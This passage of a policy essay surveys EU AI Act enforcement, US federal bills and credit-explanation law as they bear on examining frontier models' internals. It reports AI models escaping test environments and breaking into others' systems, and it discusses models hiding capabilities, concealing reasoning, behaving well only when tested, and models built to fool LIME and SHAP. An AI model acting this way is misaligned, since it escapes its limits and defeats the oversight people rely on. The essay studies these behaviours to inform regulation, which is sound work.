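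If the AI Office disagrees, it can issue guidance, which signatories have agreed to follow when they interpret the Code. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to apply the Code consistently. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that the Office can also draw on. If the dispute continues, the Commission can find that the developer has broken the Act, and the developer can challenge that decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

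The Commission could make the same argument against companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, because Article 55 itself requires evaluation protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The Commission would lack only the Code's definitions and its specific duty to minimise deception during tests.

This arrangement avoids freezing a technique in law, because the standard rises as the methods improve. But a developer cannot know exactly when an experimental method has become a legal requirement. Evidence that a method works may also be hard to obtain, since outsiders cannot test most white-box methods on closed models. If one company has the only convincing results and keeps them as trade secrets, the AI Office can hardly expect that company's rivals to use the same method.

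### The power to examine a model

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If this isn't enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the European Commission can demand for an evaluation. This may include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while interacting with it. Activations are part of a model's state as it runs, so this wording appears to allow steering. The Commission may ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners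 are doing, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare the model for their tests.

| Who examines the model | Access to internals | Permission to change activations |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators before release, inside or outside the company | Activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate" | Not stated |
| Outside evaluators after release | Chains of thought, but no general right to activations or weights | Not stated |
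| The Commission and its appointed experts | May include weights and system state | Apparently yes |

Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not routinely demand the weights of every model. But if a developer's case for safety relied on a deception probe, examiners would have good reason to rerun the probe, try it on other prompts and test whether it still worked after small changes to the model. None of the American state laws gives an agency comparable power.

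The penalties are also much larger. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. In urgent cases, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and of a risk of serious damage.

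It is less clear whether the Commission has the expertise and equipment to examine a frontier model's internals. In May 2026, before these powers applied, it depended on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without reaching an agreement on access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. By September the Commission was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Steering experiments on a frontier model would need considerable computing power and experts in the methods, who often work for the companies under examination. The Commission's rules on independent experts require it to consider any contracts an expert has had with developers in at least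 the previous 12 months.

### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions, one about copyright and summaries of training data, and the other about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

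The questions about evaluations are the most relevant to interpretability. Nemko Digital, which sells compliance services, reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* that the Commission wants to know what access developers gave outside evaluators and how they responded to the evaluators' safety recommendations. The replies could show whether developers consider it "appropriate" to let outsiders study activations. Signatories should already be describing evaluators' access in their Model Reports, so the AI Office can compare the replies with those reports.

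On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from test environments over the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

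It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, citing the news outlet Rapporteur). If the difficulty comes from less legible chains of thought, Measure 7.5 may already have required the companies to describe it in their Model Reports. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because Model Reports are confidential.

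Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including evaluation results. This is a fair criticism of enforcement so far. The Commission can demand extensive access to a model, but when it requests information, it still receives the developer's own account.

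OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

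Formal proceedings would also test how far the Act applies to a developer's internal work. The Act has exemptions for research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports a broad reading of the Act, since its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout development, including before release. An interpretability test would also be most useful before release, because the developer could still retrain the model or withhold it.

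## Federal bills in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act, but members of Congress have introduced several bills since 2025 that would regulate frontier developers. Three of them take different approaches to examining a model. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require developers to give the Department of Energy a model's weights on request. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925) would make the largest developers hire government-licensed private organisations to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) would leave testing to developers and have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, decide what they must publish.

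| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | H.R. 8094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | September 2025 | July 2026 | March 2026 |
| Who could examine a model's internals | The Department of Energy, using the weights | Auditors and licensed verifiers, where "reasonably necessary" | Nobody outside the company |
| Mentions interpretability | No | No | No |
| After a bad finding | Report to the developer and advice to Congress | Recommended corrections, or an emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent | The developer may have to publish it |
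| Penalties | At least $1 million a day for refusing to take part | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Those in the existing FTC Act |

### Handing the model to the government

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. The Department of Energy would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to take part and supply whatever the programme needs, which may include source code, training data, model weights and architecture details.

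With the weights and the code, the Department could run the model on its own computers. It could record activations, train probes and steer the model without revealing to the developer which layers or prompts it was studying. This would let it check claims that a feature causes a behaviour, as well as claims that the feature is present in the model. But it would have to protect a second copy of the weights from theft. The bill provides for classified testing but contains no rules on how the Department should store what it receives.

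The programme would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes "scheming behavior" such as hiding its true capabilities and objectives. Behavioural tests are weakest at detecting this kind of behaviour, and interpretability could help most here. Yet the only kind of test the bill describes in any detail is adversarial testing, in which experts try to get round a model's safeguards. The Department could request a model's weights without having to examine its internal activations.

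If the Department did find a hidden objective, it would send the developer a formal report on the risk and develop recommendations for containing it. The result would also inform the Department's advice to Congress, which is due within 360 days of enactment and could propose licensing or nationalisation. But the Department could not stop a cooperating developer from releasing a model that failed every test, because the ban on deployment applies only to developers that refuse to take part or withhold requested material.

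Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because it penalises withholding information, and predicts that it will turn into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding. Without new funding, the Department might struggle to pay for the computing power and specialists needed for experiments on a frontier model.

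### Public disclosure through the FTC

Representative Don Beyer, who introduced H.R. 8094 with two colleagues, presented it as an answer to the "black box" problem. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*, he argued that users need to know more about how a model was built and what its results are based on, particularly when a biased model could keep someone from getting a loan or a home.

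Under the bill, developers would describe their training data, the model's intended uses and limitations, its scores on standard benchmarks, and the computing power it needs. This information would not show how the model works internally. A developer could disclose all of it without knowing, for example, whether its model reaches "Austin" through Texas or has memorised the answer.

The FTC could go further, because the list sets only the minimum. Its rules would have to improve transparency about the "testing" and "operations" of models, and it would have to reassess those rules every year. It could therefore make developers report their interpretability tests, and how often those tests miss known faults, without a new act of Congress. Developers could not redact these reports merely to protect trade secrets, although the state laws allow that. They could still redact what is necessary for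 security, which might include the design of a deception probe.

The bill exempts "fully open-source" models, a term it does not define. The exemption would matter less for interpretability than for other kinds of disclosure, since outsiders can study a model's internals once they can download its weights. But the weights do not reveal the training data or the developer's own test results.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100, offers some support for a legal duty to disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added new indicators and assessed companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also found companies tend to disclose their evaluations but give limited information about their methods. H.R. 8094 would mostly require the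 evaluation information that companies already tend to publish, because its list covers a model's performance but not explicitly the method behind the score.

The FTC would enforce only the duty to disclose, so a developer could publish an alarming result and keep selling the model. Reactions to the bill have still been fairly positive. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that TechNet, an industry group, supports federal transparency rules. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, was more doubtful and thought companies might be wary of FTC rulemaking while critics accuse the agency of politicisation. The bill's main advantage for interpretability is that the FTC could update the rules every year, and such wariness could weaken that advantage.

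### Audits and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The duties described here come from the bill's text of 22 July, the day before it was introduced.

Every company that trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to publish a transparency report with each release. A company with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion in that time would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO).

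The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, would check compliance with the developer's own framework. An IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's other safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

An IVO could request unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for its work. This might well include experiments on the model's activations, but the bill is unclear on this. If a developer refused, the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so readers could at least tell that a finding of no problems was based only on the model's outputs.

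The bill does mention a model's "internal representations" in its rules on emergency orders. A government order suspending a model would also cover later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, weights or internal representations. The bill would bar states from requiring developers to provide certain things, including access to weights. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this restriction targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill could therefore prevent states from giving outsiders a right to examine weights, and it would not create an explicit federal one.

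Suppose an IVO found that a model often concealed its reasoning from its developer. It would report the weakness to the developer and the Department of Commerce and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO another seven to say whether it considered that response adequate. The developer would also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the bill sets no penalty for simply rejecting a recommendation, and leaves the rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory to regulations.

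If the IVO concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, though the Secretary could renew a final order on new findings. An alarm from a probe might justify a provisional order while examiners ran further tests, but it would probably not be enough for a final order, because a tendency to deceive does not by itself show that a catastrophe is imminent.

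The bill also bars developers from knowingly giving a "false impression" in their transparency reports. The ban could apply to a developer that reported no signs of deception while knowing that its probe missed most deceptive models.

### A licence that depends on the method

To obtain a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. The organisation would have to describe its benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods, and explain how it would update them as the models changed. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only if every element of the plan was "adequate to ensure" that the models the organisation assessed met the bill's standard. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the organisation's methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to pose unacceptable risks that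 it had not identified.

This would keep up with the science better than a method written into statute, because each IVO could use its own method, such as deception probes or circuit tracing, and change it in the way its plan provided. Under the state laws the developer chooses the method itself, but here it could only choose an IVO whose method it liked.

The FRONTIER Act requires revocation when a method no longer works for verifying that a risk is acceptably low, not merely when a better method exists. An IVO could therefore rely on behavioural tests for years after someone had developed a good probe. The EU's "state of the art" standard would put more pressure on the IVO to switch. Under the FRONTIER Act, interpretability would become necessary mainly if behavioural tests stopped working, for instance because models could reliably recognise a test and behave well during it.

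If most IVOs relied on behavioural tests and the Under Secretary found these obsolete, most of them would lose their licences at once. The largest developers would still have to hire a licensed organisation, and there might be none left. The Under Secretary would therefore have a strong reason to delay the finding, and the outdated tests would go on producing clean reports until then. The Under Secretary could act early more easily if the law gave IVOs a fixed period to replace a failing method. The text does not include one, though the regulations might.

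No current interpretability method is "adequate to ensure" that a model is safe, in the words of the licensing standard, and behavioural tests may not be either. An official who applied the standard strictly might therefore license nobody. The duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the first licence, so such an official could postpone independent verification indefinitely. The restriction on state rules does not depend on any licence, so it could take effect while there was still no verifier.

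A more lenient official would have to decide how much error to accept. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model hides a dangerous tendency, and an IVO's probe finds nothing. If the probe misses 10% of such models and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 1%. If it misses 70%, the chance is still about 7%. The IVO has to weigh the probability of a catastrophe against the model's benefits, so it could reach opposite verdicts on the same model at 1% and 7%. The Under Secretary would therefore need each method's miss rate, but the bill does not explicitly require applicants to provide it.

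The Under Secretary could consult expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, and could order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. An IVO could subcontract specialised work, such as a steering experiment, to another organisation bound by the same independence rules. These provisions would work only if enough specialists had no ties to the developers, a difficulty the European Commission also faces.

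Money could also compromise an IVO's judgement. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises a similar draft from Anthropic because developers might pay the evaluators' salaries. The FRONTIER Act would bar developers from linking an auditor's fee to the result, but leave most conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to regulations. It would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. The threat of losing its licence would then be the main thing stopping an IVO from using a poor method that its clients liked.

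### The Senate proposals and the White House accord

By mid-September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft. It would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care usually requires the precautions a reasonable company would take. If a cheap and reliable interpretability test existed, a developer that skipped it might breach that duty, though a court probably wouldn't rule on this until someone had been harmed.

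A coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. The FRONTIER Act would provide the audits but take away much of the states' freedom.

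On 24 September four senators from both parties introduced a narrower bill, the AI Systems Transparency Act. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* reports that companies would have to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse and dangerous behaviour. The bill covers open and closed models and would require companies to update their disclosures after substantial changes. The FTC would enforce it, according to both WGMD and Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026).

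The same senators had written to eight AI companies in December 2025 about the risks chatbots pose to users, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025). In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Katie Britt, they called model and system cards the nearest thing AI has to nutrition labels. Outsiders can check a nutrition label by testing the food, but they need white-box access to check a claim about a closed model's activations. The disclosures that WGMD lists do not include such access.

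The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could ask to examine a model's internals, but a company could refuse without breaking the law. The administration had already drawn criticism for sharing an earlier AI framework only with technology companies. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that outside experts need to know what counts as a violation, as they do in banking. Likewise, a promise to check a model's internals means little if outsiders cannot find out what counts as passing.

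In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The group's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), had called for confidential quarterly reports to the federal government on automated AI research, including how far humans oversee it, with material changes reported within four business days. Such reports could help a regulator judge interpretability work. Developers already use AI models to label the features that sparse autoencoders find, and a model that misled its developers might also mislabel evidence about its successor, so a regulator would need to know which parts of the analysis a person had checked.

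Some members of Congress want to go beyond testing and disclosure. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

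### Prospects in December 2026

None of these proposals appears to have become law by the start of December. In June, Legisletter's *S. 2938* and *H.R. 8094* listed both bills as having made no progress since their referral to committee. The FRONTIER Act was also still in committee in September, according to LegiScan. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Parts of S. 2938 might return in another form, since a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn has sections with the same headings on compulsory participation and the evaluation programme. The White House accord does not depend on Congress.

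According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects broader support for protecting model weights from theft, and possibly for whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress. None of these measures would require developers to examine their models' internals.

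Amodei published a new outline for legislation on 30 November. According to Common Dreams, he proposed independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". If these evaluators had the same access as a company's interpretability researchers, they could run probes and steering experiments themselves. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that Congress should begin with a joint select committee on automated AI research.

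## Credit decisions: a law that already requires explanations

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Some now score applicants with machine-learning models that their own staff cannot fully explain. Regulators and courts have therefore had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation of a model's decision, a question that state laws on frontier developers do not address.

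### What lenders must tell a rejected applicant

The Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. A lender that refuses an application, closes an account or worsens its terms must send an adverse-action notice, which either gives specific reasons or explains how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the stated reasons to be the principal ones for the decision. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score.

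The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of these rules. *Comment for 1002.9* says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the notice has to mention it. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor mattered, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived there long enough. The CFPB also thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

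Lenders can choose how to pick the reasons. The CFPB accepts comparing the applicant with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. These methods can rank the reasons differently even in a simple points system, and a lender could lawfully use either ranking. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence and 12 for level of debt. If all applicants average 18 and 19, residence is the bigger shortfall, at 8 points against 7. If applicants near the pass mark average 13 and 17, debt is the bigger shortfall, at 5 points against 3.

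### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), issued in May, told lenders that they still had to explain a refusal when their model was too complex for them to identify the reasons. A lender that could not give specific and accurate reasons with a particular model could not use that model. An endnote covered software that explains a model's decisions after the fact. Because such explanations only approximate the model, lenders had to be able to validate them, which the CFPB warned might be impossible for less interpretable models.

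The CFPB issued a second circular in September 2023. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned lenders not to tick the closest box when the real reason was something else. If a model rejected someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that profession predicted income. The American Bankers Association complained that the CFPB had issued the circular without consulting the banking industry.

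On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but it also planned to reduce enforcement to what statutes require. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed both circulars in June 2026.

The withdrawal had a limited legal effect because the circulars were policy statements that never bound lenders. Most of the requirements they described came from Regulation B and its official interpretation, which still contained the accuracy rule in August 2026. The main loss is the endnote about validating explanations, though a court could reach the same conclusion from the accuracy rule alone. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out that lenders who ignore the law still risk private lawsuits.

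A more important change took effect on 21 July 2026. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a new version of Regulation B asserts that the Act does not cover practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group. NCLC lists three major changes, and none of them concerns adverse-action notices. But suppose several notices show that a lender is rejecting people for a factor that mostly affects one ethnic group. The applicants have the same right to the notices as before, but would now find it harder to use them in a claim under the Act.

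### The European right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to such decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough to show how the firm had arrived at her score.

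A second Austrian court had to decide what the firm should hand over. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian court's expert asked for the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. He also asked for a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

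The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Disclosing the algorithm alone does not meet this standard, because most people could not understand it. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

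The expert and the Court wanted information for different purposes. A customer needs an explanation short enough to understand, while someone checking its accuracy may need the formula and many other people's scores, so one document will rarely suit both.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Once these rules apply, Article 13 will require developers to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. This right can apply even if a human made the final decision, whereas the GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated decisions. Neither article specifies a method of explanation.

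### How LIME and SHAP assign a decision to input variables

LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) are two popular tools for explaining a model's decisions. In their general form, both change the inputs and measure how the output changes, so unlike probes and circuit tracing, they need only black-box access.

To explain one refusal, LIME creates thousands of artificial applicants by randomly changing the real applicant's data, and scores each one with the model. It then fits a simple formula, a weighted sum of the input variables, to match these scores as closely as possible, counting errors more heavily the more an artificial applicant resembles the real one. The weights in the formula are the explanation. If the formula fits well, a large weight on debt means that small changes in debt would change this applicant's score considerably.

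SHAP instead divides the gap between the applicant's score and the average score among the variables. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Imagine revealing the applicant's data one variable at a time and updating the expected score after each step. Each variable gets credit for the change it causes, averaged over every possible order of revealing them. If v(S) is the expected score when only the variables in the set S are known, then with two variables the share of the first is

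φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

The first bracket covers the order in which variable 1 comes first, and the second covers the order in which it comes second. With 20 variables there are over a million sets to evaluate, so the software usually estimates the result from a sample.

### One score, two explanations

The formula leaves open what to assume about variables that have not yet been revealed. The answer can depend heavily on this choice.

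Suppose a credit score equals x₁, and a second variable x₂ always equals x₁. For instance, x₁ could be the age of the applicant's oldest account according to the lender, and x₂ the same figure from a credit agency. Both variables are centred so that each has an average of 0. The applicant has a value of −4 on both, so her score is 4 points below average.

One standard calculation, called interventional, fills in the unknown variables with values from random applicants, regardless of the known values. The other, called conditional, uses only applicants who match the known values. The two give different results when only x₂ is known. The interventional calculation takes x₁ from a random applicant, so the expected score is 0. In the conditional calculation, x₂ = −4 implies x₁ = −4, so the expected score is −4.

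| Variables revealed | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | −4 | −4 |
| x₂ only | 0 | −4 |
| Both | −4 | −4 |

Using the interventional column, the formula gives

φ₁ = ½(−4 − 0) + ½(−4 − 0) = −4

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(−4 − (−4)) = 0

The conditional column gives

φ₁ = ½(−4 − 0) + ½(−4 − (−4)) = −2

φ₂ = ½(−4 − 0) + ½(−4 − (−4)) = −2

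Both results are correct under their definitions, and each adds up to −4. The interventional result (−4, 0) describes the formula, which does not use x₂. The conditional result (−2, −2) describes how much knowing each variable helps predict the score, and x₂ helps as much as x₁.

A notice based on the first calculation would therefore name only the lender's figure, while one based on the second would name both variables. The main reason can change too. Suppose the score also includes a third variable, unrelated to the others, on which the applicant is 3 points below average. It gets −3 under either calculation. It would rank second in the interventional explanation, behind x₁ at −4, but first in the conditional one, where the other two variables get −2 each.

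Regulation B probably favours the interventional calculation here, because the reasons must relate only to factors the lender scored. But that calculation also has a weakness, because it fills in the missing values by running the model on applicants whose x₁ and x₂ differ, and no such applicants exist. The model's outputs for these imaginary applicants determine the explanation the real applicant receives.

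### Misleading explanations and disagreement between methods

Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built deliberately discriminatory models and trained a second classifier to distinguish real people's data from the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. The combined model based its decision on a sensitive variable such as race or gender when the input looked real, and switched to a harmless rule when it looked artificial. The explanations therefore mostly reflected the harmless rule, even though the model applied the discriminatory one to real people.

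The team tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Both tools ranked the sensitive variable as most important when the model was not disguised, but usually put a harmless variable first when it was. The disguise worked less well on SHAP than on LIME, and the sensitive variable often still appeared lower in SHAP's ranking. The team built these models to deceive, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary credit models produce misleading explanations. But when a lender has a reason to cheat, a clean explanation from either tool is only weak evidence that its model does not rely on a sensitive variable.

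Honest users can also get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 (84%) had encountered explanation methods that disagreed in their everyday work. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets of tables, text and images. One measure was the share of the most important variables that two methods had in common. If two methods each list four reasons for a refusal and agree on two, they score 50%. Disagreement was common, and the people they surveyed had no principled way to resolve it, so they often chose whichever method they preferred.

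A lender could also exploit such disagreement by running several methods and reporting the result with the least embarrassing reasons. Regulation B limits this by requiring the notice to include every principal reason. But applying this rule requires knowing which variables were the principal reasons, and the methods give different answers.

Later work suggests that better software will not fully solve the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions, such as whether a small increase in a variable would raise or lower the score. SHAP may still work well on a typical credit model, because the proof shows only that such failures are possible, but a lender cannot assume that it does. The researchers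 also found that simply running the model many times with changed inputs can work better when the question is clearly defined.

The Court of Justice suggested something close to this. A lender can say "with €2,000 less debt, we would have approved you" without dividing the score among variables, and can check the statement by running the model again. It can still be poor advice if other variables always change when debt does.

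Methods that examine a model's internals can also give conflicting explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their experiments differed too much to compare directly. Even with access to the model's internals, then, the applicant might still not have known which of her two explanations to believe.

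### Why flawed explanations can still help applicants

Adverse-action notices are still useful despite these results, because applicants often need only enough information to notice that something is wrong. If a notice mentions missed payments and the applicant has never missed one, she can suspect that the credit agency has confused her with someone else, even without knowing exactly how many points the mistake took off her score. The CFPB gave helping applicants spot errors as one of the main purposes of the notice, along with helping people improve their credit and discouraging lenders from discriminating.

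An explanation can serve this purpose even if it divides the score in a questionable way. In the example above, suppose the lender recorded the wrong age for her oldest account and the credit agency copied the mistake. Both calculations would point her to the account's age, and correcting the record would solve the problem.

Notices are less helpful when the data are correct and the fault is in the model. An applicant who learns that "length of residence" counted against her cannot tell whether the lender weighed it sensibly or used it as a stand-in for ethnicity. Someone would have to compare many decisions or examine the model to find out. Slack and colleagues' experiment matters most here because a disguised model could keep race out of the notice.

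### What carries over to frontier models

Regulation B holds lenders responsible for the accuracy of the reasons they give for credit decisions but lets them choose how to find those reasons. A reporting law could treat claims about a model's internals in the same way.

The ban on ticking the closest box would also be useful in AI reporting laws. The sentence "An analysis of the model's internals found no evidence of deception" may be loosely true, but like "insufficient projected income", it would be too vague to comply.

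The CFPB's endnote on validation applies even more strongly to circuit tracing, because its graphs describe only a replacement model. The Shapley example also shows that definitions that look like technical details can determine the answer. A developer should therefore report both its findings and what it compared the model's activations with.

AI reporting laws could also benefit from the Court of Justice's treatment of trade secrets. A developer would have to give the redacted details to an authority, which would decide what others may see, whereas SB 53 allows the developer to keep them to itself.

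An adverse-action notice explains a single decision, while a developer who reports that a model does not deceive people makes a claim about all of the model's behaviour. An applicant can often spot a false reason because she knows her own finances, but nobody has comparable knowledge of every conversation a model might have.

Sampling only partly closes this gap. Suppose examiners check 1,000 randomly chosen responses and find no deception. Even if they would recognise every case, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to about 3 million deceptive responses in a billion. The estimate also assumes that later conversations resemble the sample, which would be false if the model deceived people only in rare situations.

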